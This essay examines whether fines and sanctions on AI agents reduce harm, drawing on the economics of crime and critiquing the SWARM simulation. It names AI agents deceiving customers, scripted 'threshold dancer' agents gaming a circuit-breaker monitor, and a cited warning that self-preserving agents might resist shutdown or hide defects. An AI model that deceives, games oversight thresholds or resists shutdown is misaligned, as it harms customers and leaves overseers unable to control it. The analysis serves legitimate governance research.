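# Does making misbehaviour unprofitable for AI agents reduce harm?

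## What a penalty on an AI agent changes and what it leaves alone

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Companies use agents to trade, write code and deal with customers. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and instructs it. The developer, often a different company, is the organisation that trained the agent's model. Agents sometimes break rules while pursuing their goals. One old remedy is to make violations unprofitable by attaching a penalty, or sanction, to each one. Economists have analysed this remedy for people since Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. It is less clear whether it works on software, or what should count as working.

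Suppose a brokerage's trading agent deceives a customer about a price. The brokerage gains 80 and the customer loses 150. A regulator finds out and fines the brokerage 100. The fine makes the deception unprofitable, leaving the brokerage with a net loss of 20, but the customer has still lost 150.

| | Brokerage | Customer | Treasury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, no fine | +80 | −150 | 0 | −70 |
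| Deception, treasury keeps the fine | −20 | −150 | +100 | −70 |
| Deception, customer receives the fine | −20 | −50 | 0 | −70 |
| No deception | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A payoff is what an agent or its operator gains or loses from an action, in money, points or reward. Here the fine of 100 lowers it from +80 to −20. Harm is the damage an action does to others, measured separately from anyone's payoff, and it is 150 in every row where the deception happens. The fine is a transfer, which means it moves value from one party to another without changing the harm done. If the customer receives it as compensation, the brokerage bears 100 of the customer's loss. That matters to the customer, but the total harm is still 150, as it would be with no fine.

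Economists model fines as transfers. In *Law, public enforcement of*, a survey for an economics dictionary, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) generally treat fines as costless to society because they are "mere transfers of money". The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, similarly lists fines beside fees and donations in its glossary entry *current transfer receipts*.

Fines also don't go to the victim by default. Under its *Financial Penalty Scheme*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, keeps enough to cover certain enforcement costs and pays the rest to the Treasury. It uses the money it keeps to cut other regulated firms' fees the next year. A deceived customer gets nothing from this scheme and would have to seek compensation separately.

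Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, apply anti-cartel rules to groups of AI agents. They describe sanctions as designed to push the expected payoff from collusion below the payoff from compliance. That fairly describes what a penalty is for, but it leaves out harm. The fine of 100 fits the description, yet the first customer is as badly off as before. If the fine reduces harm at all, it does so by preventing later deceptions, each of which would have cost somebody 150. We need evidence to know whether it prevents them, because the arithmetic of the fine can't show this.

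### Deterrence, incapacitation and prevention

Deterrence is a fall in violations that happens because potential violators expect a penalty. For example, the brokerage expects another fine, so it instructs its agent to stop making claims about prices it has not checked. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from NIJ, the US Department of Justice's research institute, calls deterrence a theory of choice in which people balance the benefits and costs of crime.

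The expected penalty is the certainty of a penalty multiplied by its severity. Certainty is the probability that someone detects, proves and penalises a violation, and severity is the size of the penalty, here 100. If the regulator audits a quarter of the agent's trades and can prove every deception it finds there, certainty is 0.25. The expected penalty is then only 25, so deception is profitable again.

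Polinsky and Shavell point out that deterrence depends on how certain and severe people perceive the penalty to be. A regulator may double its audits and see no change until the firms notice. This is a small complication for a brokerage with a compliance department, but a much larger one for a language model, because somebody has to put the information about enforcement where the model can use it.

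A penalty can also reduce harm without deterring anyone, by incapacitating the violator so that it can no longer act, whatever its goals. If an exchange revokes a trading agent's access key, the agent can't place any more orders, though its model and instructions are unchanged. Prison is the usual human example, and Polinsky and Shavell add taking away driving licences and barring firms from a market. They also note that when threats have little effect on someone, a low expected sanction may be best for deterrence, but a heavy one may still be worth imposing to keep that person from doing damage. They had people with insanity in mind, but the same reasoning applies to software that doesn't take fines into account.

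Violations stop once an agent is suspended, whether the suspension deterred it or only removed its access, so the two effects are easy to confuse in data. Restoring access helps tell them apart. If the agent deceives a customer the next morning, the suspension did not deter it.

Prevention means blocking a harmful action before it takes effect. The brokerage's messaging system could check every price the agent quotes against the market and refuse to send a false one. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, observe that this comes naturally in software, where code can make an action impossible. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, likewise separates who pays after a failure from what stops the action, writing from an engineer's perspective. A fine could have protected the first customer only if the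 brokerage had expected it, whereas a working filter would have done so regardless.

### The agent, the training process and the people behind them

A penalty can act on the running agent, on the training process that produces the model, or on the operator or developer. These mechanisms have little in common, which is easy to miss because "penalty" can refer to any of them.

Penalties on a running agent take away points, access or time. Idowu and colleagues list several that a platform can use. It can lower an agent's trust score, so that the agent wins fewer valuable transactions, or reject its output and force it to generate another. It can switch off communication channels, shared memory or particular tools. It can also confine the agent to a few counterparties, remove it for a fixed period, or bar it for good. A suspension has a direct effect, but a lost point does nothing until it affects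 something else, such as the text the model reads, other parties' willingness to deal with the agent, or a later round of training.

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, designs rules for a knowledge base that AI agents write and review together. The sanctions escalate from warnings to rate limits, suspended privileges and finally bans. Johnson says they can deter agents that keep a memory and operators who pay attention. For the others, the sanctions only contain the damage, as when a rate limit slows an agent that has no record of being limited.

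In training, the penalty is a lower reward. The developer has a model attempt many tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer might subtract 100 points whenever a simulated trader misquotes a price. These points only affect how the algorithm adjusts the weights, and nobody hands them over or receives them. Idowu and colleagues describe a refinement that applies the penalty to several recent steps, including the moves that led up to the violation. However, the scoring procedure can only penalise violations it detects, so a deception it misses earns full reward.

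Fines, forfeited deposits, lawsuits and lost licences work on the operator and the developer in the ordinary way, because they are people and firms. DeBardeleben accepts that liability gives organisations reason to prevent and repair harm, but adds that it affects the model only indirectly, through decisions about deployment. Polinsky and Shavell discuss a parallel case, a firm and its employee. A firm that expects to pay for the harm its employees do has good reason to supervise them. If an employee is fined more than they can pay, the firm and the employee together avoid part of the fine, so the firm should be fined instead, at least for the part the employee cannot pay. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay in full judgment-proof, and an AI agent is an extreme case. If it controls a wallet with 30 in it, a fine of 100 collects only 30, and an agent with no wallet pays nothing. Liability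 law determines which of the humans behind the agent must pay instead.

### How a penalty reaches a running model

A person who has paid a fine remembers it. A running language model usually has no equivalent, for two separate reasons.

One obstacle is that the agent's weights stay fixed after deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how a developer usually trains a model, freezes the weights, evaluates it and deploys it, after which users interact with the frozen model for months. Nothing that happens in those months, including a fine, changes the weights. Continual learning, in which a model updates while it serves users, would remove this obstacle.

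The other is that a model may keep no memory between sessions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its main programming interface as stateless by default, which means that the operator's software resends the whole conversation with every request. A test feature can store a conversation, but only until five minutes after its last request. The operator assembles the history and may include replies that the model never wrote. So the trading agent in the example can begin the day after the fine with the same weights and instructions, and no trace of the fine in its input. Johnson concludes that sanctions on such agents have to work as access controls that the system enforces, because they cannot rely on the agent learning from experience.

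There are four ways around this. First, someone can mention the penalty in the model's instructions or in the conversation. Johnson's design includes a status page where agents and operators can look up their sanctions, and makes them responsible for checking it. Second, the agent can keep a record. Anthropic offers a memory tool that lets Claude write notes to files and read them in later sessions. Those files sit on the operator's infrastructure, so the operator can delete a note about last week's fine. Third, the developer can retrain the model. Fourth, someone who bears the cost can reconfigure the agent. For example, the brokerage that lost 20 can rewrite the instructions, stop the agent from messaging customers, or buy a different model. This works even if the model has no information about the fine, because the fine deters the brokerage.

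Telling a model about a penalty, or having it remember one, only gives it information, and scholars disagree about whether it will act on that information. Hyland-Wood and colleagues hold that these agents do not fear punishment and have no interests of their own, but act from a prompt and a profile. They therefore use findings about human deterrence to decide what to test, but not to make predictions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also expresses doubt, because the motivations of AI agents may differ markedly from those of people and companies.

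The contrary view is that penalties can work without fear. *How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to the objection that penalties work by frustrating desires and inflicting pain. It argues that an agent is goal-oriented in a purely behavioural sense, meaning that it acts in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. On this view, a penalty only needs to obstruct the agent's goal.

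Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) go further in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, arguing that a sanction can deter an AI agent that cannot deserve blame, because the agent counts the sanction beforehand as a cost. Their running example is also a trading agent, which manipulates a market because that is the best available way to make the profit it was built to maximise. The argument assumes that the agent predicts the outcomes of its actions, values them all in one unit, counts its user's financial losses among them, and picks the action with the highest expected value. A language model instructed to "maximise today's trading profit" may fit that description only loosely. It may not count a fine that arrives next month and goes to the legal department.

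DeBardeleben warns against trying to close the gap by giving agents a stake in their own future. A system with strong incentives to preserve itself might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority, in which case the penalty would have given it a reason to evade control.

### The harm test

A penalty can change payoffs without reducing the damage, so it has to be judged by whether measured harm fell, counting harmful acts that moved elsewhere. This movement, called displacement, occurs when harmful acts shift to another place, time, target, method or actor after enforcement. For example, an agent displaces its violations if it loses points for deceiving customers on one exchange and then deceives them on another.

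The usual criminological definition of displacement is slightly narrower. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists changes of time, place, target, tactic and offence, but uses the term only when existing offenders adapt, and "replacement" when new offenders take over. This distinction is hard to apply to AI agents. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer who responds to a sanction on "Model A" by deploying "Model A.1", whose parameters differ by one per cent and whose reputation is clean. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the question of whether sanctioned operators should be able to create new agents, and discusses blockchain registers that permanently record who created each agent. A customer who loses 150 is just as badly off if the agent responsible is new, so the count should include both displacement and replacement.

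The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* uses invented figures to show how to calculate the net effect. Crimes in the area police target fall from 200 to 100. In one comparison area they rise from 100 to 150, which is displacement. In another they fall from 75 to 50, a spillover of benefits that criminologists call diffusion. The net effect is 75 fewer crimes, whereas counting only the targeted area would give 100.

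Harm can still rise when the number of violations falls, because some acts do more damage than others. Suppose penalties on an exchange eliminate 100 deceptions that would have cost customers 150 each, but 50 new deceptions appear in private messages to elderly investors and cost them 400 each. There are then 50 fewer violations, but total harm rises by 5,000, because the new deceptions cost 20,000 and the penalties prevented only 15,000 in losses. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls this malign displacement. It calls displacement benign when the new acts do less harm than the ones they replaced.

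A fair measurement also needs a comparison group that the penalty could not have influenced, since harm might have fallen anyway. It must look for displaced acts in an area wide enough to include them but small enough that they are noticeable in the total. Too narrow an area is an acute problem for AI agents, because an exchange that studies only its own violation log cannot distinguish an agent that has stopped deceiving people from one that has moved to a competitor or come back under a new key.

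## Formal models and scripted simulations

A formal model of penalties can show how much harm they would prevent if violators responded in a given way, and what could undo that benefit. It can't show that people or AI agents really respond that way, because the modeller has to assume the response. Scripted simulations, in which software agents follow fixed routines, have the same limitation, but the assumption is written into the code and is easier to overlook.

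### Becker's model of crime

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out the model behind most later economic work on penalties. He assumed that a person commits an offence if it promises more than the best other use of their time and resources. On this view criminals have ordinary motives, and only their costs and benefits differ. Let Y be the gain from an offence, p the probability of conviction, and f the punishment converted into money. The offender's expected utility is then

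EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U measures how much the offender values each amount of money. For someone indifferent to risk, who minds a certain loss of 30 exactly as much as a one-in-ten chance of losing 300, the comparison reduces to Y − pf. If the alternative is to do nothing, the offence pays when the gain exceeds certainty times severity, and the penalty deters it when the gain is smaller.

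Such a person treats certainty and severity as interchangeable. Becker pointed out that someone who dislikes risk responds more to a larger fine, while someone who enjoys risk responds more to a higher chance of conviction. Judges had long believed that certainty matters more than severity, which in Becker's model would mean that offenders like risk. Field studies are needed to test whether the judges were right.

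Becker looked for the probability of conviction, p, and the punishment, f, that minimise the total loss to society rather than the number of offences. That total is the net damage from offences, plus the expense of catching and convicting offenders, plus the social cost of punishing them. Fines add almost nothing to it because they only transfer money. Prison costs society more than it costs the prisoner, because other people also have to pay for the guards and the building.

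Becker defined net damage as the harm to everyone else minus the offender's gain. A brokerage that gains 80 by costing a customer 150 does net damage of 70. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974, first published 1970) doubted that the gain should be subtracted, and asked what evidence there was that society values the utility somebody gets from murder, rape or arson. The choice affects any measurement of harm, because counting the gain makes a more profitable deception look less damaging even when the customer's loss is the same.

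### One thousand possible violations

In a hypothetical market, trading agents could commit 1,000 deceptions. The gains range evenly from 0 to 100, and each deception would cost a customer 150. A regulator detects and proves one in ten and imposes a fine of 300 for each, so the expected penalty per deception is 30. If the operators know this, care only about money and control their agents completely, they give up the 300 deceptions worth less than 30 and go ahead with the other 700. Harm falls from 150,000 to 105,000, and the regulator can expect to collect 21,000 in fines.

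Now suppose nobody responds to the fine, perhaps because the agents don't know about it and their operators never check. All 1,000 deceptions happen, harm stays at 150,000, and expected fines come to 30,000, which is more than the regulator would collect if the fine prevented some of the deceptions.

| | Deceptions | Harm to customers | Expected fines | Violators' gains after fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
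| No penalty | 1,000 | 150,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Full response | 700 | 105,000 | 21,000 | 24,500 |
| No response | 1,000 | 150,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Full response, but 200 deceptions move to an unpoliced exchange | 900 | 135,000 | 21,000 | 27,500 |
| Full response, but violators can pay only 100 | 900 | 135,000 | 9,000 | 40,500 |

Violators end up with 20,000 when they ignore the fine and 24,500 when they respond to it. Judging the fine by how much it cuts the payoff from misbehaviour would therefore make it look more effective when violators ignore it, even though no customer is then any safer.

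In the displacement row, 200 of the 300 deterred deceptions move to an exchange with no regulator, where each still costs a customer 150. The last column assumes that these 200 gain 15 each on average, the same as the full 300. The regulator's log holds about 70 proven deceptions, as in the full-response case, although harm is 30,000 higher. Such movement fits the theory well. Stigler described the professional criminal as choosing the place with the highest expected income and moving between areas like a salesman.

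When violators can pay only 100, the expected penalty is 10 instead of 30. Only 100 deceptions become unprofitable, and harm is again 135,000. Raising the fine wouldn't change this, because the regulator would still collect only 100. If more audits let the regulator prove three deceptions in ten, the expected penalty would return to 30 and harm to 105,000.

### How large the penalty should be

Polinsky and Shavell give the standard rule, which goes back to Bentham, that the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. For a harm of 150 and a detection probability of 0.1, the fine is 1,500. The expected penalty then equals the harm, so someone indifferent to risk goes ahead only if the gain is larger than the harm. None of the 1,000 deceptions has a gain that large, so the fine would eliminate all of them, as would any fine above 1,000. Becker similarly found that the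 best number of offences is zero if every offence harms others more than it benefits the offender and enforcement costs nothing.

The rule allows some harmful offences. Suppose a delivery company's agent can gain 200 by parking illegally and causing delays that cost other drivers 150. The rule lets the company break the law and pay the penalty. Economists count that as a success because the gain exceeds the harm by 50, but the drivers have lost 150 unless somebody compensates them. Becker argued that the ideal fine compensates "victims" exactly, but he explained in a footnote that he meant the rest of society, including people the offence didn't affect.

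Enforcement also costs money. A fine of 3,000 imposed with probability 0.01 gives the same expected penalty, 30, as a fine of 300 imposed with probability 0.1, but requires a tenth of the audits. Becker's model therefore favours the largest possible fine and few audits. Polinsky and Shavell add that even then, the best policy usually keeps the expected penalty below the harm. The acts that one more audit would deter are those whose gains nearly equal their harm, so deterring them saves society little compared with the cost of the audit. An economically ideal budget can therefore leave some harmful acts undeterred. If violators are risk-averse, the best fine may also be well below the maximum, because a rare but enormous fine imposes a large risk on everyone who might have to pay it.

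A penalty deters less when the regulator mistakenly clears deceivers or fines honest traders. Suppose the regulator examines a tenth of all trades, wrongly clears a fifth of the deceptions it examines, and wrongly fines a tenth of the honest trades it examines. A deceiver then expects to pay 24 (0.1 × 0.8 × 300) and an honest trader expects to pay 3, so deceiving adds only 21 to the expected fine. With full response, the fine deters 210 deceptions instead of 300, and harm is 118,500. Polinsky and Shavell note that wrongful fines also give honest operators some reason to leave the market. Both errors matter for AI agents wherever an automatic detector decides which of thousands of actions to penalise.

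### Violators who cannot pay

Becker recognised that fines are not enough when the harm exceeds an offender's resources, and suggested prison or other punishments for the shortfall. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how the shortfall affects behaviour. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like a liability of $30,000. They may therefore take up a risky activity they should have avoided, as in Shavell's example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. They may also take too little care once the activity is under way.

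This undermines the case for large fines and few audits. If the violators in the example have 300 each, the regulator that audits one trade in a hundred and charges 3,000 can collect at most 300 per violation. The expected penalty is then 3, so the fine deters only 30 deceptions, and harm is 145,500. Once a fine takes everything a violator owns, only a higher chance of being caught can raise the expected penalty.

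Shavell also found that the care injurers take depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability an injurer pays whenever it causes harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose an operator can check its agent's prices with effort it values at 10, and this cuts the chance of a 150 loss from 20% to 10%. The check is worth making because it prevents 15 in expected harm. An operator with assets of 60 won't make it under strict liability, because checking lowers its expected payment only from 12 to 6. It will under negligence, because checking removes the whole expected payment of 12. In this example, operators check under strict liability only if their assets exceed 100, and under negligence only if they exceed 50. Shavell's general proof shows that care under strict liability starts at zero for the poorest injurers and rises with their assets.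 Under negligence it jumps to the efficient level while assets are still smaller than the possible loss.

One drawback of a negligence rule is that a court has to know what proper care is and whether the operator took it. Polinsky and Shavell also point out that a party that takes proper care pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it engages in the activity too much. For example, an operator that checks every price could run ten thousand trading agents without paying for the errors the checks miss.

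A regulator can also keep fines within a violator's means by penalising the dangerous act itself rather than the harm it causes. Polinsky and Shavell observe that a fine for using a substandard chemical tank can be smaller than a fine for a spill, because most substandard tanks don't leak. In the price-checking example, skipping the check adds 15 to expected harm. If the regulator could detect every skipped check, a fine of 15 for each would be enough, and an operator with 30 could pay it.

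Insurance alone doesn't close the gap. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for liability they would never have borne. Shavell concluded that people with few assets often won't buy it, and that those indifferent to risk never will. People who do buy cover take proper care if the insurer can observe their precautions and adjust the premium, but may take less care if it can't. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, considered requiring people to hold assets or insurance before they can take part in an activity. This can improve behaviour but may shut out some poorer parties who ought to take part. A bond that an operator posts in advance works on the same principle.

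### Penalties that make worse acts more attractive

Stigler objected to very severe penalties mainly because they remove the reason to choose a lesser offence. He wrote that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, the thief may as well take $5,000. Economists call the incentive to choose the less harmful act "marginal deterrence".

Suppose a trading agent's operator can mislead either one customer, gaining 50 and causing harm of 150, or a pension fund, gaining 70 and causing harm of 600. The expected penalty is 10 for misleading the customer and 40 for misleading the fund. The operator would net 40 from the customer and 30 from the fund, so it picks the customer. If the regulator then raises the expected penalty for misleading a customer to 40, the operator would net only 10 from the customer, so it switches to the fund. The heavier penalty reduces the operator's payoff from 40 to 30 but increases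 the harm from 150 to 600.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that if penalties are to rise steeply with harm, the lowest may have to be too low to deter minor violations. A regulator can partly avoid this problem by varying the likelihood of punishment instead, for example by investigating frauds on pension funds more thoroughly than small misquotations. Stigler expected governments to do this anyway, since they pursue major offenders more persistently.

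He also calculated that if each offence carries a probability p of conviction, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1, an agent that deceives 20 customers has an 88% chance of at least one conviction. If the first conviction brings permanent suspension, an agent facing the same p would on average deceive ten customers, including the one that leads to its conviction, and cause total harm of 1,500. Suspension prevents the agent from deceiving more customers unless the operator brings it back under a new name.

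### SWARM, a simulated market with penalties

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) introduces SWARM, a simulation in which software agents propose deals to each other under various rules and charges. The main experiments use scripted agents, whose type largely determines the quality of their work. Honest agents usually make good progress on a task, opportunistic agents do middling, less consistent work, deceptive agents inflate their scores without producing anything useful, and adversarial agents try to cause harm. Each scenario runs for 20 rounds of 15 steps, and the results are averages over five random starting points.

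SWARM gives each deal a probability p of being beneficial, rather than sorting deals into good and bad. It first calculates a score between −1 and +1 from task progress (weight 0.4), the amount of rework, the objections of automatic checkers and the other party's engagement (0.2 each). The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−2 × score)) then converts the score into p, so a score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 0.5 gives about 0.73.

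Two quantities follow from p. The surplus S is what the two parties can expect to gain between them, and E is the expected harm to everyone else:

S = p × s⁺ − (1 − p) × s⁻

E = (1 − p) × h

In the baseline scenario, a good deal creates s⁺ = 2, a bad one costs the parties s⁻ = 1, and a bad one also does outside harm of h = 2. The payoffs of the proposer (a) and the counterparty (b) are

payoff of a = θS − τ − cₐ − ρₐE + w × rₐ

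payoff of b = (1 − θ)S + τ − c_b − ρ_bE + w × r_b

Here θ is the proposer's share of the surplus, which is one half in every scenario, and τ is a payment from proposer to counterparty, which cancels out in the sum of the two payoffs. The term c is the total of taxes, audit penalties and lost deposits, and the last term is a reward for a good reputation. The parameter ρ (rho) is the fraction of the expected harm to others that the rules charge to each agent, from none at ρ = 0 to all of it at ρ = 1.

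Aiersilan and Savitt measure safety by toxicity, the average of 1 − p over all accepted deals. It is a rate, so it can stay the same while total harm falls, if agents make fewer deals. It also can't reach zero, because the formula never gives a p above 0.88, which leaves toxicity of at least 0.12 even for perfect work. In the authors' sensitivity test honest agents average a p of 0.74, so a market made up entirely of honest agents would still show toxicity of about 0.26. (The same test gives adversarial agents an average of 0.098, lower than the formula allows, so its figures may be only approximate.)

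### Charging agents for the harm they do

As ρ rose from 0 to 1 in six steps, toxicity stayed at 0.3150 and its standard deviation at 0.0062, while welfare fell from 262 to −67.5. The paper describes this as a collapse in welfare without any gain in safety.

Toxicity didn't change because the simulation subtracts the charge from an agent's payoff without letting it affect the quality of the agent's work or its willingness to deal. Aiersilan and Savitt list this as a limitation, writing that the agents mostly treat taxes, freezes and audits as "mere accounting penalties". Like the no-response row of the 1,000-deception example, the simulation shows that a payoff can fall by any amount while harm stays the same, but it doesn't test whether agents capable of responding would have done so.

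The paper reports a fall in welfare but doesn't define welfare. The natural reading is that it is the sum of all the agents' payoffs. At ρ = 0, that sum leaves out the harm to outsiders. At ρ = 0.5, each party pays for half of the harm, so the sum counts it once. At ρ = 1, both parties pay for all of it, so the sum counts it twice, and nobody in the model receives the money.

On this reading the charges at ρ = 1 come to 330, the whole drop in welfare, and the harm itself is half of that, or 165. Rounded to whole numbers, the accounts look like this:

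| ρ for each party | Reported welfare | Charges paid | Harm to outsiders | Total, counting charges as a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 262 | 0 | 165 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 97 | 165 | 165 | 97 |
| 1 | −68 | 330 | 165 | 97 |

If the charges go to a treasury, society as a whole is equally well off at every level of ρ. The drop from 262 to −67.5 then reflects only a transfer from the agents to the treasury, and outsiders suffer the same damage.

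The payoff equations support this interpretation. At a toxicity of 0.315, an average deal in the baseline set-up creates a surplus of about 1.06 and outside harm of 0.63. Total harm of 165 then implies about 262 deals with a combined surplus of 276. After subtracting taxes and other costs, this is close to the reported figure of 262. If only one party paid, the same drop would imply about 523 deals and a surplus of 552, more than twice the reported figure.

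On the project's website, SWARM's *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems* reports a similar result. Populations with only 20% honest agents reach 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones, but it calls this "a measurement artifact of externality pricing" that disappears when ρ is at least 0.5, the level at which harm to outsiders is counted in full. Below that level, a dishonest population can appear better off because measured welfare leaves out part of the harm.

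### Taxes, audits and freezes

Aiersilan and Savitt also varied the other rules one at a time. A transaction tax applies to every deal, good or bad. A random audit adds a penalty when it finds a violation. A circuit breaker temporarily suspends an agent once its recent toxicity passes a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter.

| Rule | Setting | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | none | 0.294 | 136 |
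| | 30% | 0.313 | 72 |
| Audits | none | 0.299 | 112 |
| | half of all deals | 0.300 | 107 |
| Circuit breaker | threshold 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| | threshold 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| | threshold 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| | threshold 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The tax nearly halved welfare, and toxicity rose slightly. The authors call the tax a pure deadweight loss, meaning a cost that benefits nobody. That is too strong if anyone collects the revenue, but the tax did not improve safety in these runs. Honest and deceptive agents pay the same rate, so there is little reason to expect the tax to make agents safer.

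Audits made almost no difference to toxicity. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that low audit rates may already deter as much as audits can, or that the penalties were too small. The first explanation doesn't fit their figures, because toxicity was the same with no audits. The second assumes that the agents can respond to penalties. If they can't, a larger penalty would only have lowered payoffs further.

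The circuit breaker did change toxicity. It works by incapacitating agents, so it doesn't need them to respond. Tightening the threshold from 0.80 to 0.35 reduced toxicity by about 8% and welfare by about 26%. Tightening it further to 0.20 raised toxicity above its starting level, probably because honest agents score about 0.26, so a threshold of 0.20 freezes them too. Total harm may still have been lowest at 0.20, because the low welfare suggests agents were making far fewer deals, which the toxicity rate wouldn't reflect.

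Some agents in SWARM, called "threshold dancers", can avoid a freeze by aiming for a score just good enough to escape it. The scenario containing them had the highest welfare of any scenario, 355, and a toxicity of 0.353. Their tactic was scripted, so the scenario shows how much harm evasion could do if agents adopted it, not whether a real agent would discover it. In another scenario, where four of the eight agents were adversarial, the market stopped after an early period of exploitation. Toxicity there was 0.308, close to the baseline, even though the later rounds had no deals and therefore no harm.

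The paper's headline comparison is less informative than these single-rule tests because its two scenarios differ in more than their rules. "Strict governance" had the same toxicity as the ungoverned baseline, 0.300, and 40% lower welfare. But the baseline has three honest agents, one opportunistic and one deceptive, while the strict scenario adds a second opportunistic agent and an adversarial one. The strict scenario also raises the harm from a bad deal from 2 to 3 and changes the other payoffs. Since toxicity was equal despite a worse set of agents, the rules could have helped. The circuit-breaker results also suggest this, because loosening the breaker raised toxicity. Those tests appear to use the strict scenario, since welfare at the breaker's usual settings is identical (108.50).

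### Agents that can refuse a deal

If taxes and reputation are ignored, the payoff equations at their baseline values make a deal with no charge profitable for both parties whenever p is above 0.33. However, the harm to outsiders exceeds the parties' combined gain unless p is above 0.60. Agents that responded to these payoffs by accepting every profitable deal would therefore accept many that do net damage.

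Charging each party half of the harm follows the rule that the expected penalty should equal the harm, and it moves the break-even point to exactly 0.60. Charging each party the full harm moves the point to 0.71, so agents would turn down some deals that do more good than harm. Harm would fall in either case, because self-interested agents would refuse the worst deals.

In a companion simulation, Aiersilan and Savitt combined the charge for harm with a threshold for accepting deals that could adapt. At ρ = 1, toxicity was 34% lower and welfare 137% higher than with a fixed threshold. They conclude that the earlier collapse came from the agents' inability to adapt and had little to do with the charge itself.

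The result supports part of that conclusion. Toxicity counts only accepted deals, so it falls when agents reject bad proposals, even if nobody proposes fewer of them. The acceptance rule therefore works partly as a filter. The paper also describes learning agents that improve their work after a rejection, which is closer to deterrence, though they are responding to a lost deal and not necessarily to the charge. The reported comparison is between an adaptive threshold and a fixed one at the same ρ, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. That would require comparing adaptive agents at ρ = 0 with the same agents at ρ = 1.

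Aiersilan and Savitt also connected SWARM to language models, using older ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. Agents based on the Llama model made eight times as many proposals as the scripted agents but received nearly the same payoffs. Hostile instructions to the Claude models produced no statistically significant change across 19 comparisons. In a market with deceptive traders, GPT-4o mini refused about 73 of 80 possible deals. Aiersilan and Savitt take these runs as evidence that their rules work for language models without modification. The runs show that SWARM can score a language model's deals and calculate its charges, but none of them compares the same model's behaviour under a higher and a lower penalty.

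## Field studies of people: certainty and severity of punishment

In Becker's model, certainty and severity are interchangeable for someone indifferent to risk. Real offenders seem to respond fairly consistently to a greater chance of being caught, but a harsher penalty often makes little difference.

In *Deterrence*, a chapter that draws on his 2013 review of the research, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed mainly the previous twenty years of economics research. They found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions, and they describe the overall evidence for deterrence as mixed. In his review, Tyler (2025) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

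Simple comparisons between places can't establish whether enforcement reduces crime, because crime also affects enforcement. A city with a crime wave may hire more police, which makes police look like a cause of crime. The more convincing studies use changes in enforcement that were unrelated to the crime rate, or randomly assign people or places to different treatments.

### More police

Levitt (1997) studied police hiring in US cities around elections, when politicians have reason to recruit officers regardless of the crime rate. Evans and Owens (2007) studied hiring paid for by federal grants. Nagin reports that studies of police numbers consistently find less crime where there are more police resources.

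He puts more trust in studies of sudden changes in policing. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but fraud, which depends less on whether an officer is in sight, changed less. This difference matters because AI agents' likely offences are closer to fraud than to robbery. Klick and Tabarrok (2005) studied crime in Washington, D.C., during four periods in 2002 and 2003 when the government raised the terrorism alert level. Crime around the National Mall fell by a statistically significant amount. Police presence there reportedly rose by half, but that figure is anecdotal, so it is hard to say how much crime each extra officer prevented.

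Where police patrol also matters. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police. Sherman and Weisburd (1995) ran the first randomised trial of concentrating patrols on such "hot spots". They roughly doubled patrols at some hot spots, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Braga later reviewed nine evaluations of hot-spot policing. Seven found significant reductions in crime, and there was no sign that much crime had moved to the surrounding streets.

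### Being caught and being punished

The certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities. Suppose the police catch 20% of burglars, prosecutors charge 80% of those caught, and courts convict 75% of those charged and jail 50% of those convicted. A burglar's chance of jail is then 6% (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5). Catching twice as many burglars would raise it to 12%, and so would jailing everyone convicted. Nagin points out that the field evidence is almost all about the chance of being caught, so it does not support laws that make prison mandatory after a conviction.

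Nagin also distinguishes officers who catch offenders after a crime from those whose presence stops a crime from happening, whom he calls sentinels. He thinks sentinels provide most of the deterrence from policing. Evidence that arrests deter crime, beyond taking offenders off the street, is limited, and faster responses to emergency calls don't seem to produce more arrests. But sentinels may not work through fear of punishment alone. A robber who sees an officer may give up because the robbery would probably fail, which is closer to prevention than to deterrence.

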